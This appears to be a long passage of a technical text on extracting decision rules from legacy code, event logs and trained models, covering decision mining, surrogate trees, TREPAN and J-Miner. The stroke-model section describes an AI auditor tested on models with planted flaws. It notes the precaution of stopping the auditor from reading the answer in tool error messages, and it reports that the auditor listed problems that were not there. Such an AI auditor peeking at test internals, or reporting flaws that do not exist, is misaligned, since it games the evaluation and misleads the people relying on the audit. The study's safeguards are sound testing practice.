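The second data set was a log of travel expenses, and the methods had to find out when a trip counts as overspent. The basic tree again scored 100%, with the rule that the overspent amount exceeds 10.11, but that amount is just another record of the outcome. Rozinat and van der Aalst include only attributes that staff had entered before the decision, which helps to keep such columns out. Another method found that a trip is overspent if the declared total exceeds the requested budget. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma consider this rule more meaningful, but they had to infer the real rule from a description of the data. The rule they prefer was right in only 83% of cases, so it is probably incomplete.

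The third data set recorded whether applicants accepted loan offers. All three methods scored between 70% and 73% on it, but most of the conditions they found made no sense. One rule predicted acceptance whenever the credit score differed from the monthly cost. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma suggest that the deciding factor, such as an offer from another bank, may not be in the log. They recommend treating mined rules as candidates for an expert to assess, and accepting that a log may yield no meaningful rule.

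### Steps that leave no trace

Decision mining also depends on knowing which branch each case took, and some branches leave no entry in the log. Rozinat and van der Aalst handle these invisible activities by following the branch to the next activity that does appear. This works only if that activity belongs to one branch. If the branches rejoin first, their method leaves the branch out of the analysis. For example, if the shop's program logged requests and payments but not refusals, the analyst could infer a refusal from a request without a payment. If the program logged only payments, every case in the log would be an approval, and a decision tree would have no refusals to distinguish from approvals.

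Skipped steps can also lead the software to link a decision to the wrong data. De Leoni and Mannhardt describe a loan process in which staff verify the applicant again each time the loan is renegotiated. If staff skip one verification, the software may treat the previous result as the basis for the new decision. Aligning each case with the closest path that the process model allows corrects this. The software then marks the skipped verification's result as missing and ignores steps that happened out of order, such as a verification done after the assessment it should have informed.

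### Recording what users do

Some old systems keep no usable log, and their code may be lost or unreadable. Stroulia, El-Ramly and colleagues on the CelLEST project recorded people using the system instead. *User Interface Reverse Engineering in Support of Interface Migration to the Web* (2003) describes how they replaced the users' terminal program with one that looked the same but saved every screen and keystroke. Their software grouped similar screens, with each group representing one state of the system, and then worked out which commands led from one state to another.

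This example also comes from an insurer, whose staff type a command to see the expenses on a claim. The recordings contained nine instances of the command. The first word was always a number, and no number appeared more than twice, so the software classified that position as user input. The second word was always "xs", and every instance ended with the Enter key. The recovered pattern is therefore a claim number, then "xs", then Enter.

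Patterns like this describe how to operate the system, not its decision rules. They also cover only the functions that people used during the recording. One recording of the US Library of Congress catalogue contained 406 screens of 17 kinds. A user needed eight rounds of adjustment to get a satisfactory grouping, which still had 17 screens in the wrong group and six superfluous groups. After a person corrected the groups, the software still misidentified 8% of new screens, while an alternative method misidentified 3.4%. Stroulia and colleagues therefore had an expert user review the results.

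The screens may be more useful than the commands to an analyst studying decisions. If the shop's refund screen displayed "customer since 2011", a recording would preserve the attribute that the event log left out, and the analyst could add it to the decision table.

### Combining code and logs

Code and logs each fill gaps in the other, so Radaelli Junior and colleagues proposed a method that uses both. It uses slicing to extract individual operations, such as calculations and database updates, from the code. The software then adds lines that write a log entry at the start and end of each operation. The team recompiles the program and runs it through its most common scenarios. A process-mining algorithm uses the resulting log to work out the control flow, meaning the order of the operations and the points where the program branches or repeats.

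In the refund program, this method would tag the addition of 15 days on line 6. If the scenarios included a long-standing customer, the log would show the addition in some runs and not in others. The analyst could infer a branch from this, but to recover the ten-year condition behind it, they would have to log the customer's standing as well or go back to line 5 of the code. If the team chose only the most common scenarios, line 6 might never run. The Christmas block would not appear in the log either, so the method can't distinguish a dead rule from a rare one without further checks. Radaelli Junior and colleagues were still building a prototype when they published the proposal, so it gives no evidence of how well the method works on a real system.

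### Asking people and watching them work

An interview can supply a rule in a form that no log contains. In Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma's inspection example, the process model shows only the question of whether the dimensions are in tolerance. They note that an analyst has to talk to an expert to learn the full rule, which is that every measured feature must lie within its own range. The expert can also explain that the ranges come from the drawing, which the basic tree missed.

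But people often describe the policy when an analyst asks about their practice. A clerk at the shop will probably answer "30 days", because that is the limit printed on the receipt and what happens on most days. Asking about particular cases, such as the last return accepted after day 30, and then looking them up works better. Software can test general statements like the clerk's against the log. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) presents a system that turns an expert's knowledge into formal rules about the order of activities, counts how often the log satisfies or violates each one, and reports the figures to the expert. A similar check of "no refunds after day 30" would find the 12 approvals, and the manager could then say whether they were mistakes, favours or approvals whose reason nobody remembers.

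Observation reveals work that people neither record nor think to mention. Vanthienen, Martin and Depaire (2026), in *Investigating the (mis)match between electronic health records and actual nursing work*, report on 119.75 hours of observation in two wards of a Belgian hospital. The nurses carried out 1,435 interventions of 59 types and made 393 entries in the electronic record. For 24 of the types, the observer never saw a matching entry. A nurse confirmed that staff never record 12 of these, or about 20% of all types. One of the 12, keeping the surroundings safe for patients, occurred 79 times. No algorithm could extract a rule about when nurses do this from the hospital's log.

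The times in the record were also unreliable. The observer could link 313 entries to an intervention. Only 23% of these were made at practically the same moment as the intervention, 65% were made within ten minutes before or after it, and the rest were further off. Nurses entered 74% of medication administrations before giving the medicine. Vanthienen and colleagues then added 240 interventions that nurses had probably recorded in batches, matching each to the nearest possible entry. This raised the share more than ten minutes off to 46%.

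Such gaps matter for decision mining because the table for a decision includes only data with an earlier timestamp in the log. If a clerk inspects a kettle, agrees to the refund and types "damaged" afterwards, the software will exclude the damage from the analysis even though it was the reason for the refund. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, since both wards belonged to one hospital and people may behave differently when someone is watching. An analyst can find out how a workplace records its decisions by sitting with the staff for a few shifts before mining the log.

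### Past practice and policy

Even an accurate account of what staff did may not describe what the organisation wants, or what staff do now. van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, followed ten workarounds in healthcare over time. Some remained stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. Workers seemed to adopt a workaround because they needed it themselves, not because it had spread from a colleague who discovered it.

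A rule mined from a whole year's log may mix two periods with different practices, or generalize one employee's habit to everyone. Splitting the log by month and by employee often reveals either problem. If one clerk issued all the paired $300 refunds, the shop should ask that clerk about them rather than infer a rule that allows $600 refunds.

It is harder to tell whether a person or the program made a decision. Houwer tried to separate the two in a log of IT support tickets by adapting a technique that detects automated players in online games. The software reconstructed the process, but the later steps failed, partly because the log had too few attributes to distinguish human behaviour. A log that records who or what made each decision avoids the problem, but the organisation has to set it up in advance.

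Without that information, an approval on day 40 looks the same whether it came from the program's exception or from a clerk doing a regular customer a favour. The difference matters when the shop replaces the program, because the exception would disappear unless someone rebuilt it. The clerk could keep granting favours as long as the new system allowed overrides.

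## How a trained model differs from legacy code as a source of rules

Once the model has replaced the program, the shop's analyst no longer has lines 5 and 6 to consult. Logs and interviews are still useful, but slicing doesn't work on the model, which is a file of numbers.

### Location and names

A rule in code is written in specific lines, so deleting lines 5 and 6 of the refund program would remove the exception without changing any other rule. A regularity that a model has learned usually isn't stored in one place. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) explain in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* that a neural network spreads each concept over many of its units, the small calculating elements in the network, and that each unit takes part in many concepts. To remove the exception from a model, the shop would have to retrain the model or override its decisions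 from outside.

Code also includes names, such as `CUST-YEARS`. With a model, the analyst has to propose the names and may get them wrong. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise who wrote a text. If an author prefers certain topics, the classifier may be detecting the topic instead. Likewise, an internal signal that rises for the shop's long-standing customers might track their years as customers, their low customer numbers or their many past purchases. To find out, the analyst needs cases where these differ, such as an old account with few purchases.

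### Cases that have never occurred

An analyst can read a branch of code that no case has reached. One of the dummy systems in *BlackBoxToBlueprint* returns 10 for inputs between −2 and 2, 20 for inputs at or beyond those limits, and 0 otherwise. The first two conditions cover every number, so no numerical input can produce the 0, but anyone who reads the code can see it.

A model has no branches to read. Line 9 of the old program shows what happens on day 400 for any amount. The model will also return an answer for day 400, even if the archive held no such request, but the analyst has to submit a request to see it, and each request tests only one combination of day, amount and standing. With 60 days, 500 whole-dollar amounts and 50 possible years of standing, a computer could work through all 1.5 million combinations. If the model also takes the customer's message as input, the number of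 possible inputs has no practical limit, so the analyst has to test a sample and assume that the model treats similar inputs alike. One advantage of querying is that the analyst can't mistake a dead rule, like the Christmas block, for a live one.

### When the same request gets different answers

Code normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the shop's model is a language model that answers "approve" or "refuse", and that "approve" has a probability of 0.8 for a customer of twelve years on day 40. About four in five such customers will get their money, so the enforced rule is a probability. An analyst who submits the request once has a one-in-five chance of recording a refusal. Submitting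 it 100 times estimates the probability of approval, usually to within 0.08.

Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and on most servers that order depends on how many requests arrive together. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

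Short decisions can vary much less between runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five decision models, which choose between fixed options instead of writing text. Four models repeated every decision, and the fifth repeated 96% of those it completed. The probabilities behind the decisions still changed by up to 0.11, enough to alter the outcome for a request close to a threshold.

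In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small, older OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers 50 times per question, and found less stability. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the model's most common choice for that question. The test was hard because Yagubyan used closely matched answers and shuffled their order between runs, and the order may explain some of the reversals. Borderline cases probably need the most repetition. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

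### Regularities without a reason

Somebody wrote each clause of the old program. Even if the 45-day exception came from a promotion that a programmer forgot to switch off, someone once wanted it. A regularity that a model learns is caused by its training data or design, but there may be no reason for it that anyone would defend.

Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, tested two decision models, LAYA and JEV, on the small choices that software makes around an AI agent, such as which tool to use. Reversing the order of the options changed 30.3% of LAYA's decisions and 1.8% of JEV's. When LAYA chose between a cheap and a strong model to handle each request, it picked the cheap one for 58.5% of requests in the original order and 82.3% in the reversed order, a shift that a developer is unlikely to want.

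An analyst who finds such a pattern shouldn't invent a purpose for it, which is most tempting when the pattern sounds sensible. Suppose the shop's model approved late returns of kettles more often than of toasters. This may have happened only because long-standing customers had returned more kettles, even if someone suggests that kettles break more easily. The shop never chose this rule, so its managers can't explain why it was adopted, but they can still decide whether to keep it.

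### How far the contrast holds

Real legacy code is harder to read than the eleven lines of the refund program. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) describes a method for generating realistically degraded COBOL, but experts judged the results too clean. They noted that real code is full of `COPY` statements, which pull in text from other files, and of `IF` blocks that end only with a full stop. Without the full stop on line 6, the refund program would delete old logs only while handling a long-standing customer's request. The experts also found too few `REDEFINES` clauses in the generated code. These clauses give a piece of memory a second name, which makes names less trustworthy because a program can change `CUST-YEARS` by writing to a field with a different name.

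Having the source code doesn't guarantee recovering all the rules in it. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had an AI agent rewrite 12 features of a shopping-mall management system that had been in use for over two decades. The agent worked with the source code but without human feedback. The rewritten features were compared with the originals on the rules they applied and the data they stored. Equivalence averaged 92% for the simple features and 47% for the two most complex. Some rules, such as limits kept in a database table, aren't in the program text. Ahmed and Galib count parameter files and database schemas as part of the legacy system.

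The internals of a trained model are partly readable. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) prompted three open language models with a rule to answer "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. They then copied the internal state at one layer from a run in which the condition was false into a run in which it was true. At certain middle layers, this nearly always switched the answer. The answer almost never switched when the copied state came from a run in which the condition was also true but the rule had the two words swapped. Those layers therefore carry the result of the test, not the answer word.

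They found no comparable location for the step that turns the result into an answer. An adjustment that switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl". A team that tested only the first pair would have wrongly reported a general mechanism. The condition was also written out in the prompt, and a condition learned from an archive like the shop's ten-year one may not have such a clear location.

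### What counts as the deployed system

Thavarasa and Sukumar list "If the user mentions a refund, route to billing; else to support" among typical rules in deployed prompts. Anyone with access to the prompt can read that rule, but someone who sees only the outputs could easily attribute it to the model. The deployed system includes every part that can change the decision, so a rule found in the outputs, such as allowing refunds until day 45 for customers of at least ten years, may come from any of those parts.

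| Part of the system | How it could produce the exception | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It learned the exception from the archive. | Run the model without the other parts. |
| System instructions (text sent with every request) | They tell the model to allow loyal customers 15 extra days. | Remove that sentence and resubmit the request. |
| Retrieval (software that looks up documents and adds them to the request) | It finds an old loyalty leaflet that promises 45 days. | Read what the software added, then remove the leaflet. |
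| Threshold | On day 40 the model scores long-standing customers at 0.4 and others at 0.05, and the shop approves anything above 0.3. | Look at the scores as well as the decisions. |
| Filter | A check ahead of the model approves these requests without calling it. | See whether the system called the model. |
| Human override | Clerks reverse the model's refusals for regular customers. | Compare the model's output with the final decision. |

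In the threshold case, the exception depends on both the scores and the cut-off, so it has no single location. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 would end the exception without changing the model. One part can also mask a rule in another. If a filter refuses everything after day 30, an exception in the model won't show in the outputs until somebody removes the filter.

Li found a real case of a pattern that came from outside the trained parameters. LAYA always chose the right tool from two candidates, but did so only 53.8% of the time with fifty. Much of the decline came from the released code, which limits all the options to a combined 192 tokens and so cuts each description to about four tokens when there are fifty. An analyst who tested only inputs and outputs might have concluded that the model had learned to choose badly from long lists.

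Before recovery starts, the analyst therefore has to fix or record each part:

- **Model version.** *Our Own Jev* (2026) warns that the "latest" version of a hosted model can change without its users doing anything. Requests should name an exact version, and the analyst should check that the replies name it too, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did for all 6,283 replies in its main run with one model. The temperature and the serving software belong in the same record. Even so, Li found that JEV changed 5 of 1,080 decisions after a day under the same version name.
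- **System instructions.** The analyst should save the exact text. In Yagubyan's tests, an equivalent wording changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.
- **Retrieval.** A dated copy of the document collection is necessary, along with a record of what the software retrieved for each request.
- **Thresholds and filters.** The record should include what the threshold applies to. LAYA's reply contains a "confidence" value that differs by 0.299 on average from the probability of its chosen answer, so a cut-off chosen for one would fail on the other.
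- **Human overrides.** Nobody can freeze the clerks' behaviour, but the system can log its own output separately from the final decision.

If one of these parts has to change during the work, the analyst should resubmit a fixed set of requests before combining old and new results.

### Three ways to extract rules from a network

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced a classification of extraction methods that later surveys still use. Its best-known part sorts methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use. The other parts cover the form and quality of the rules, the computation needed to extract them, and the kinds of network a method works on.

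- **Decompositional** methods derive a rule for each unit from the weights on its connections, then combine these rules. In a small refund network, one unit might switch on at ten years' standing, another for any day up to 45, and a third when both are on.
- **Pedagogical** methods treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. A simple version collects the network's answers to a set of inputs and fits a decision tree to them.
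- **Eclectic** methods combine the two. For example, a method may use the weights to find which inputs matter, then state rules that link those inputs directly to the output.

Decompositional extraction is the nearest equivalent to slicing, but it becomes impractical as networks grow. According to Diederich, the basic search at each unit grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A unit with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million combinations. The approach also assumes that single units represent meaningful concepts. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found that most methods suited networks with at most three hidden layers (those between input and output). For deeper networks, they favour black-box methods but warn that the resulting rules only approximate the network.

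Pedagogical methods resemble decision mining, except that the analyst can choose the inputs rather than rely on past customer requests. The 1995 classification predates models that analysts can question about their own rules, so analysts today have another kind of access. The table lists what an analyst can find out with each kind.

| Access | Question it can answer | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
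| Logs | What did the deployed system decide in cases that actually occurred? | Did anyone get a refund between day 31 and day 45, and who? |
| Queries | What does the system decide in a case the analyst chooses, and which changes alter the decision? | Does a request on day 40 succeed with ten years' standing and fail with nine? |
| Internal states | What information does the model use on the way to its answer? | Does a signal for ten years' standing exist, and does changing it change the answer? |
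| The model's own statements | Which rule does the model give when asked, as a candidate for testing? | Does it mention extra days for long-standing customers? |

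## Recovering a model's rules by querying it and by reading its internal states

An analyst who can query a model can collect thousands of its decisions in an hour. To get a rule from those decisions, analysts usually fit a surrogate model to them and read the rule off the surrogate. An analyst who can also see the original model's internal states can build a rule from those states instead.

### Fitting a surrogate

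The procedure has four steps.

1. **Choose the inputs.** These can be past requests, invented ones or both.
2. **Collect the model's outputs.** Scores are more useful than decisions if the model provides them, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 may both count as an approval.
3. **Fit a readable form to those outputs.** This may be a decision tree, as in decision mining, or a list of rules or a weighted sum.
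4. **Measure fidelity on held-out cases.** These are inputs the analyst did not use in step 3. A tree with enough branches can match every case it was fitted to and still fail on new ones.

In step 3, the surrogate has to learn from the model's answers rather than the correct ones. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, call this oracle coaching, with the model as the oracle. Suppose the shop's model gives customers the extra days after eight years, although the old program required ten. A tree fitted to the model's answers would put the limit at eight years, but one fitted to the archive would put it at ten, which was the old program's limit.

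Step 1 can affect whether the tree includes the exception. Suppose instead that the model learned the exception exactly, and the analyst submits the 1,000 requests from the shop's log. Only 12 of them depend on the exception, so a tree with a single split at day 30 already has a fidelity of 98.8%. The analyst could instead submit an $80 return for every combination of days 1 to 60 and 0 to 19 years' standing. The exception then decides 150 of the 1,200 requests, and the single split matches the model on only 87.5% of them, so a tree-fitting algorithm is more likely to add the ten-year condition. But the even spread exaggerates how often the exception matters in daily business, so the analyst should also measure fidelity on ordinary requests.

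### TREPAN

The best-known early version of this procedure is TREPAN, an algorithm Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree and queries the network again wherever it has too few answers.

Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data as they grow, because each split divides the cases among more branches. In the shop's log, an ordinary algorithm would have to locate the ten-year limit from only the 60 requests that fall between day 31 and day 45. TREPAN generates new requests that meet the conditions of the branch, here a return between day 31 and day 45, and has the network label them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each split.

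TREPAN also chooses which branch to split first by estimating where a split could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. It scores each unfinished branch by multiplying the share of all cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. After a split at day 30, the branch for earlier returns scores 0.9 × 0 = 0 because the tree and the network both approve every return there. The branch for later returns scores 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012, so TREPAN would split it next.

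A split can test one condition or test whether at least a certain number of conditions hold, such as two out of three. One such test can replace several ordinary splits. The tree stops growing when each branch almost certainly contains a single answer or when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits.

They tested TREPAN on four data sets, using networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. For comparison, they fitted ordinary trees directly to the correct labels.

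| Data set | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, TREPAN tree | Accuracy, ordinary tree | Fidelity, TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all four, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN trees averaged 10 splits and the ordinary trees 155.

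The promoter tree agreed with the correct labels more often than with the network it was meant to describe. It is a decent classifier, but its prediction differs from the network's in one case out of seven, which an analyst who checked only its accuracy would not notice.

A weakness of TREPAN is that it samples each attribute separately when it generates cases, so it may query the network about a 20-year-old who has been a customer for 30 years. The network will still return an output, and the tree may then include a split for behaviour that no real request could trigger.

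### An audit of 32 stroke models by queries alone

A language model can now carry out the whole procedure, including choosing the inputs. Liu and Yang, whose stroke models were an earlier example of high fidelity with low accuracy, tested how well this works on a model whose flaws were already known.

They used public data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, with 25 facts recorded about each patient at the start. They trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (an additive model), boosted decision trees and a neural network on the earlier patients to predict each of two outcomes, which gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them flawed.

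The models work in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds turns a risk of 50% into one of 27%. Each flawed copy had one of these faults:

- **An under-predicted subgroup.** The copy subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision.
- **A reversed risk factor.** Drowsiness, for example, lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it.
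- **An implausible step.** The prediction jumps up or down by 1 at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model in three independent sessions. Its only tool ran short programs that could request the model's predictions for any patients the auditor invented. It had no access to the weights, the patients' outcomes or the list of flaws. A typical session took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, and a single call could cover many invented patients. At the end of each session, the auditor had to supply a surrogate and a list of problems in a format that a program could check. Liu and Yang had fixed the judging rules before the first session.

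Before the first session, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaw, so they removed that information from the messages. Afterwards, a program searched all 1,219 calls for attempts to look inside the tool and found none in the query-only sessions. Anyone who plants a flaw to test an auditor needs similar precautions, because if the auditor comes across the answer by accident, the test doesn't show whether its method works.

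The auditor's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a conventional surrogate that Liu and Yang fitted to the same log-odds. The average gap between the auditor's surrogate and the model was 0.126 in log-odds, or about three percentage points for a patient at 50% risk. The gap was largest for neural networks, at about twice the average.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. All three failures were on the model whose flaw was the smallest of the planted reversals. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 successes in 24 tests. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws.

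### Sorting real problems from trivial ones

The auditor rarely reported only the planted flaw. Across all the sessions it reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models. To pass, a reported subgroup or step generally had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a reversed risk factor had to lower the average risk. Sixty percent of the reports failed. Liu and Yang then sorted the failures into groups, using criteria they chose after seeing the results.

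| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all of the small effects were steps in the two kinds of model whose predictions always change in steps. The median size was 0.15, enough to raise a 50% risk to 54%. These reports were correct, but few clinicians would want to read hundreds of them. The 15% are more serious, because an analyst who trusted them would conclude that the model does something it doesn't.

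On flawed models, the auditor nearly always listed the planted flaw first. But it also listed problems in 21 of 24 sessions on clean models, and in 11 of those sessions the first problem listed was not in the model. An analyst who doesn't know whether a model is flawed therefore has to check the top item, which requires only more queries. If an auditor reports that the refund model favours kettles, the analyst can resubmit a few hundred requests with "toaster" in place of "kettle" and count the changed decisions.

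The success rate also depends on what the auditor knew to look for. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it defined a problem as a misjudged group of patients, an effect in the wrong direction or an abrupt step. These are the three kinds of flaw Liu and Yang had planted. They concede that the study doesn't show what the auditor would find without this hint. The script had an even greater advantage, because its programmers knew the kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors.

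With the same prompt, an auditor of the refund model would probably find the 45-day exception, because long-standing customers are a subgroup. It would have less reason to try rewording the customer's message, so if the model refused rude requests more often than polite ones, the auditor could miss it. An analyst can reduce this risk by running a second audit with a prompt that doesn't name any kinds of problem and comparing the two lists.

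### Fidelity and length

The surrogates in the stroke study had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the conventional one. A term might add a fixed amount for each year above 70, or multiply two attributes together. Liu and Yang say the result can be tested, but that a clinician couldn't take it in at a glance. There are too many terms for a doctor to use in explaining a prediction to a patient, though a program can use them all to predict what the model will do.

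*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the trade-off as minimising the sum of the surrogate's disagreement with the model and a penalty for the surrogate's complexity. The analyst sets the size of the penalty. The table applies this to two rules for the refund model, with a penalty of 0.01 for each split in a tree, using the log and the even spread of requests described above.

| Rule | Splits | Total on the log | Total on the even spread |
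|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days for everyone | 1 | 0.012 + 0.01 = 0.022 | 0.125 + 0.01 = 0.135 |
| 45 days from ten years' standing, otherwise 30 | 3 | 0 + 0.03 = 0.030 | 0 + 0.03 = 0.030 |

The longer rule is chosen by a wide margin on the even spread, but the shorter one is chosen on the log, which leaves out the exception even though nobody decided it was unimportant. As with mined rules, the analyst should therefore check the chosen rule's errors for a pattern before accepting its length.

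Some of the length comes from a poor choice of form. The stroke surrogates could use only straight lines, bends and products of two attributes. Those terms suit a risk that rises gradually with age, but no number of them can exactly express "at least ten years and no later than day 45". A tree can express that rule with only three splits, though it needs many to approximate a straight line.

Mairhöfer and colleagues found the same dependence on form when they compared 12 ways of simplifying random forests, which combine the predictions of hundreds of trees, on 11 simulations and 67 public data sets. No method was best at everything. One method divides the cases into groups and fits a small formula to each. For numerical predictions, it matched the forest most closely on 23 of 28 public data sets. It needs few splits, but counting splits understates its length because the reader also has to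 understand every formula.

A longer surrogate isn't necessarily more faithful either. One method picks the most typical tree out of the forest and presents it unchanged. In a simulation with exponential effects, that tree had 671 splits and matched the forest's predictions worse than any other method's surrogate, though it matched the forest best in which attributes it used. In other simulations, a surrogate's predictions were close to the forest's but relied on different attributes. Mairhöfer and colleagues therefore advise comparing surrogates of different forms and choosing the simplest stable one that isn't meaningfully worse than the rest.

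*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a forest into the smallest single tree with identical outputs, which gives 100% fidelity. The algorithm needs the forest itself, not just its outputs. The search can take impractically long for large forests, and even the smallest exact tree may be too big to read.

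### J-Miner: a short rule from internal states

Trees and weighted sums need attributes such as age or days since purchase. A model that reads free text has only words as input, and rules about individual words copy it badly. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the attributes from the model's internal states. Gao, Huang and colleagues applied the method to small language models trained to sort texts, for example into spam and ordinary messages.

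1. **Translate internal states into words.** As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. A technique called the Jacobian lens converts such a list into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary. J-Miner keeps the highest-scoring words and discards those that name the categories, such as "spam", because they would give away the answer.
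2. **Turn each word into a yes-or-no variable.** The variable "cash" is on if "cash" was among the highest-scoring words anywhere in the message. The message itself need not contain the word.
3. **Rank the variables.** J-Miner compares how often each one is on when the classifier answers "spam" and when it doesn't. If "cash" is on in 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, the gap is 0.7. A rule that uses only "cash" would then be right for 80% of one group and 90% of the other, or 85% on average.
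4. **Fit a rule to the classifier's answers.** The rule uses the top-ranked variables. It either gives each one a number of points and adds them up, or combines up to five with "and", "or" and "not".
5. **Fix the rule and measure its fidelity on new texts.**

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" as negative. The variables "amazing", "bad" and "worse" are all on. "Amazing" counts towards a positive label, but the other two outweigh it, so the rule also gives "negative".

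Across six tasks with two categories each, a rule with one variable matched the classifier on an average of 76.7% of new texts, and a rule with 16 variables on 88.8%. Always giving the classifier's most common answer would match about 54%. The match rate varied widely between tasks. With 16 variables, it was 98.3% for spam but only 75.0% for sarcasm, so an analyst shouldn't present the sarcasm rule as the classifier's rule.

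An auditor will be most interested in the texts the classifier gets wrong. The tests included 281 of these, and the 16-variable rules reproduced the classifier's mistake on 66.2% of them. The rules are much less reliable on the classifier's errors than they are overall.

The variables' names also need some caution, because the printed word was in the text for only about 10% of activations. In one message, "hate" was on because of the words "dark" and "shameless", which makes sense. But "amazing" was on at "soooo" in a complaint, so it may track emphasis as much as praise. Gao and colleagues warn against reading the names as ordinary words. In a comparison on four tasks, two other ways of reading the internal states had slightly higher fidelity (90.8% and 91.7%) than the Jacobian lens (89.9%). The advantage of the Jacobian lens is that nearly all its variables have complete English words as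 names.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the classifier itself depends on the variables by deleting the words at which an important variable was on and checking whether the classifier's score changed as the rule predicted. The score changed as predicted more often than when they deleted random words, by 12 percentage points on average. Deleting words can change several variables at once, so the test is stronger evidence for the rule as a whole than for any single variable in it.

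### Better agreement with worse evidence

Running a J-Miner rule normally requires the original classifier, because the rule's variables come from the classifier's internal states. Gao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, the text reader, to predict the 16 variables from the text alone, and kept the rule the same. The table gives averages over the six tasks, and the F1 score measures how well the text reader reproduced the variables.

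| Source of the variables | Fidelity to the classifier | F1 for the variables |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own internal states | 88.8% | Exact by definition |
| Reader trained on the variables only | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader trained on the variables and the classifier's answers | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The second reader agrees with the classifier most often, although it gets the variables wrong more often than the first. This is because the rule disagrees with the classifier on about 112 texts in 1,000 even with the correct variables, so an error in the variables can accidentally make the two agree. The second reader's errors created agreement on about 83 texts in 1,000 and removed it on 39, a net gain of 44.

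The repairs outnumber the damage because the errors aren't random. The second reader learned the classifier's answers along with the variables, and 91% of its changes to the rule's score moved the score towards the classifier's answer. Similarly, a clerk who already knows that the manager will approve a refund might fill in the form so that it qualifies, which makes the reasons on the form unreliable even though the decision is right.

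The "soooo bad" message shows this on a small scale. The first reader left out "amazing" and switched on seven negative variables that the classifier's states did not contain. The answer was still "negative", but by a much wider margin. Someone who used this output to explain the decision would cite evidence that the classifier did not have.

Gao and colleagues also trained a model of the same size to copy the classifier's answers directly, without using variables or a rule. It matched 92.8% of them, and its fidelity did not differ significantly from the second reader's on any task. A text reader's high fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the reader's rule. An analyst who wants to know how the classifier decides should use the version with 88.8% fidelity, which is based on the classifier's internal states.

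### What access to the weights added

Auditors often have trouble getting access to a model's weights or internal states because vendors treat them as trade secrets. Whether an auditor should insist on access depends on the task.

Access to a model's weights has so far made little difference to describing its behaviour. When Liu and Yang repeated the stroke audit on two clean neural networks with the weights available, the mean R² was 0.951, against 0.947 from queries. They had already compared the two conditions more thoroughly on simulated networks in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), and found that being able to run calculations mattered more than having the weights. They planted a relationship in networks of 353 to 38,401 weights and asked GPT-6 Astra to find it. When Astra could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 sessions, including the 12 in which it could only query the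 network. When it had to read the weights without calculating, it did well on the smallest networks but became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

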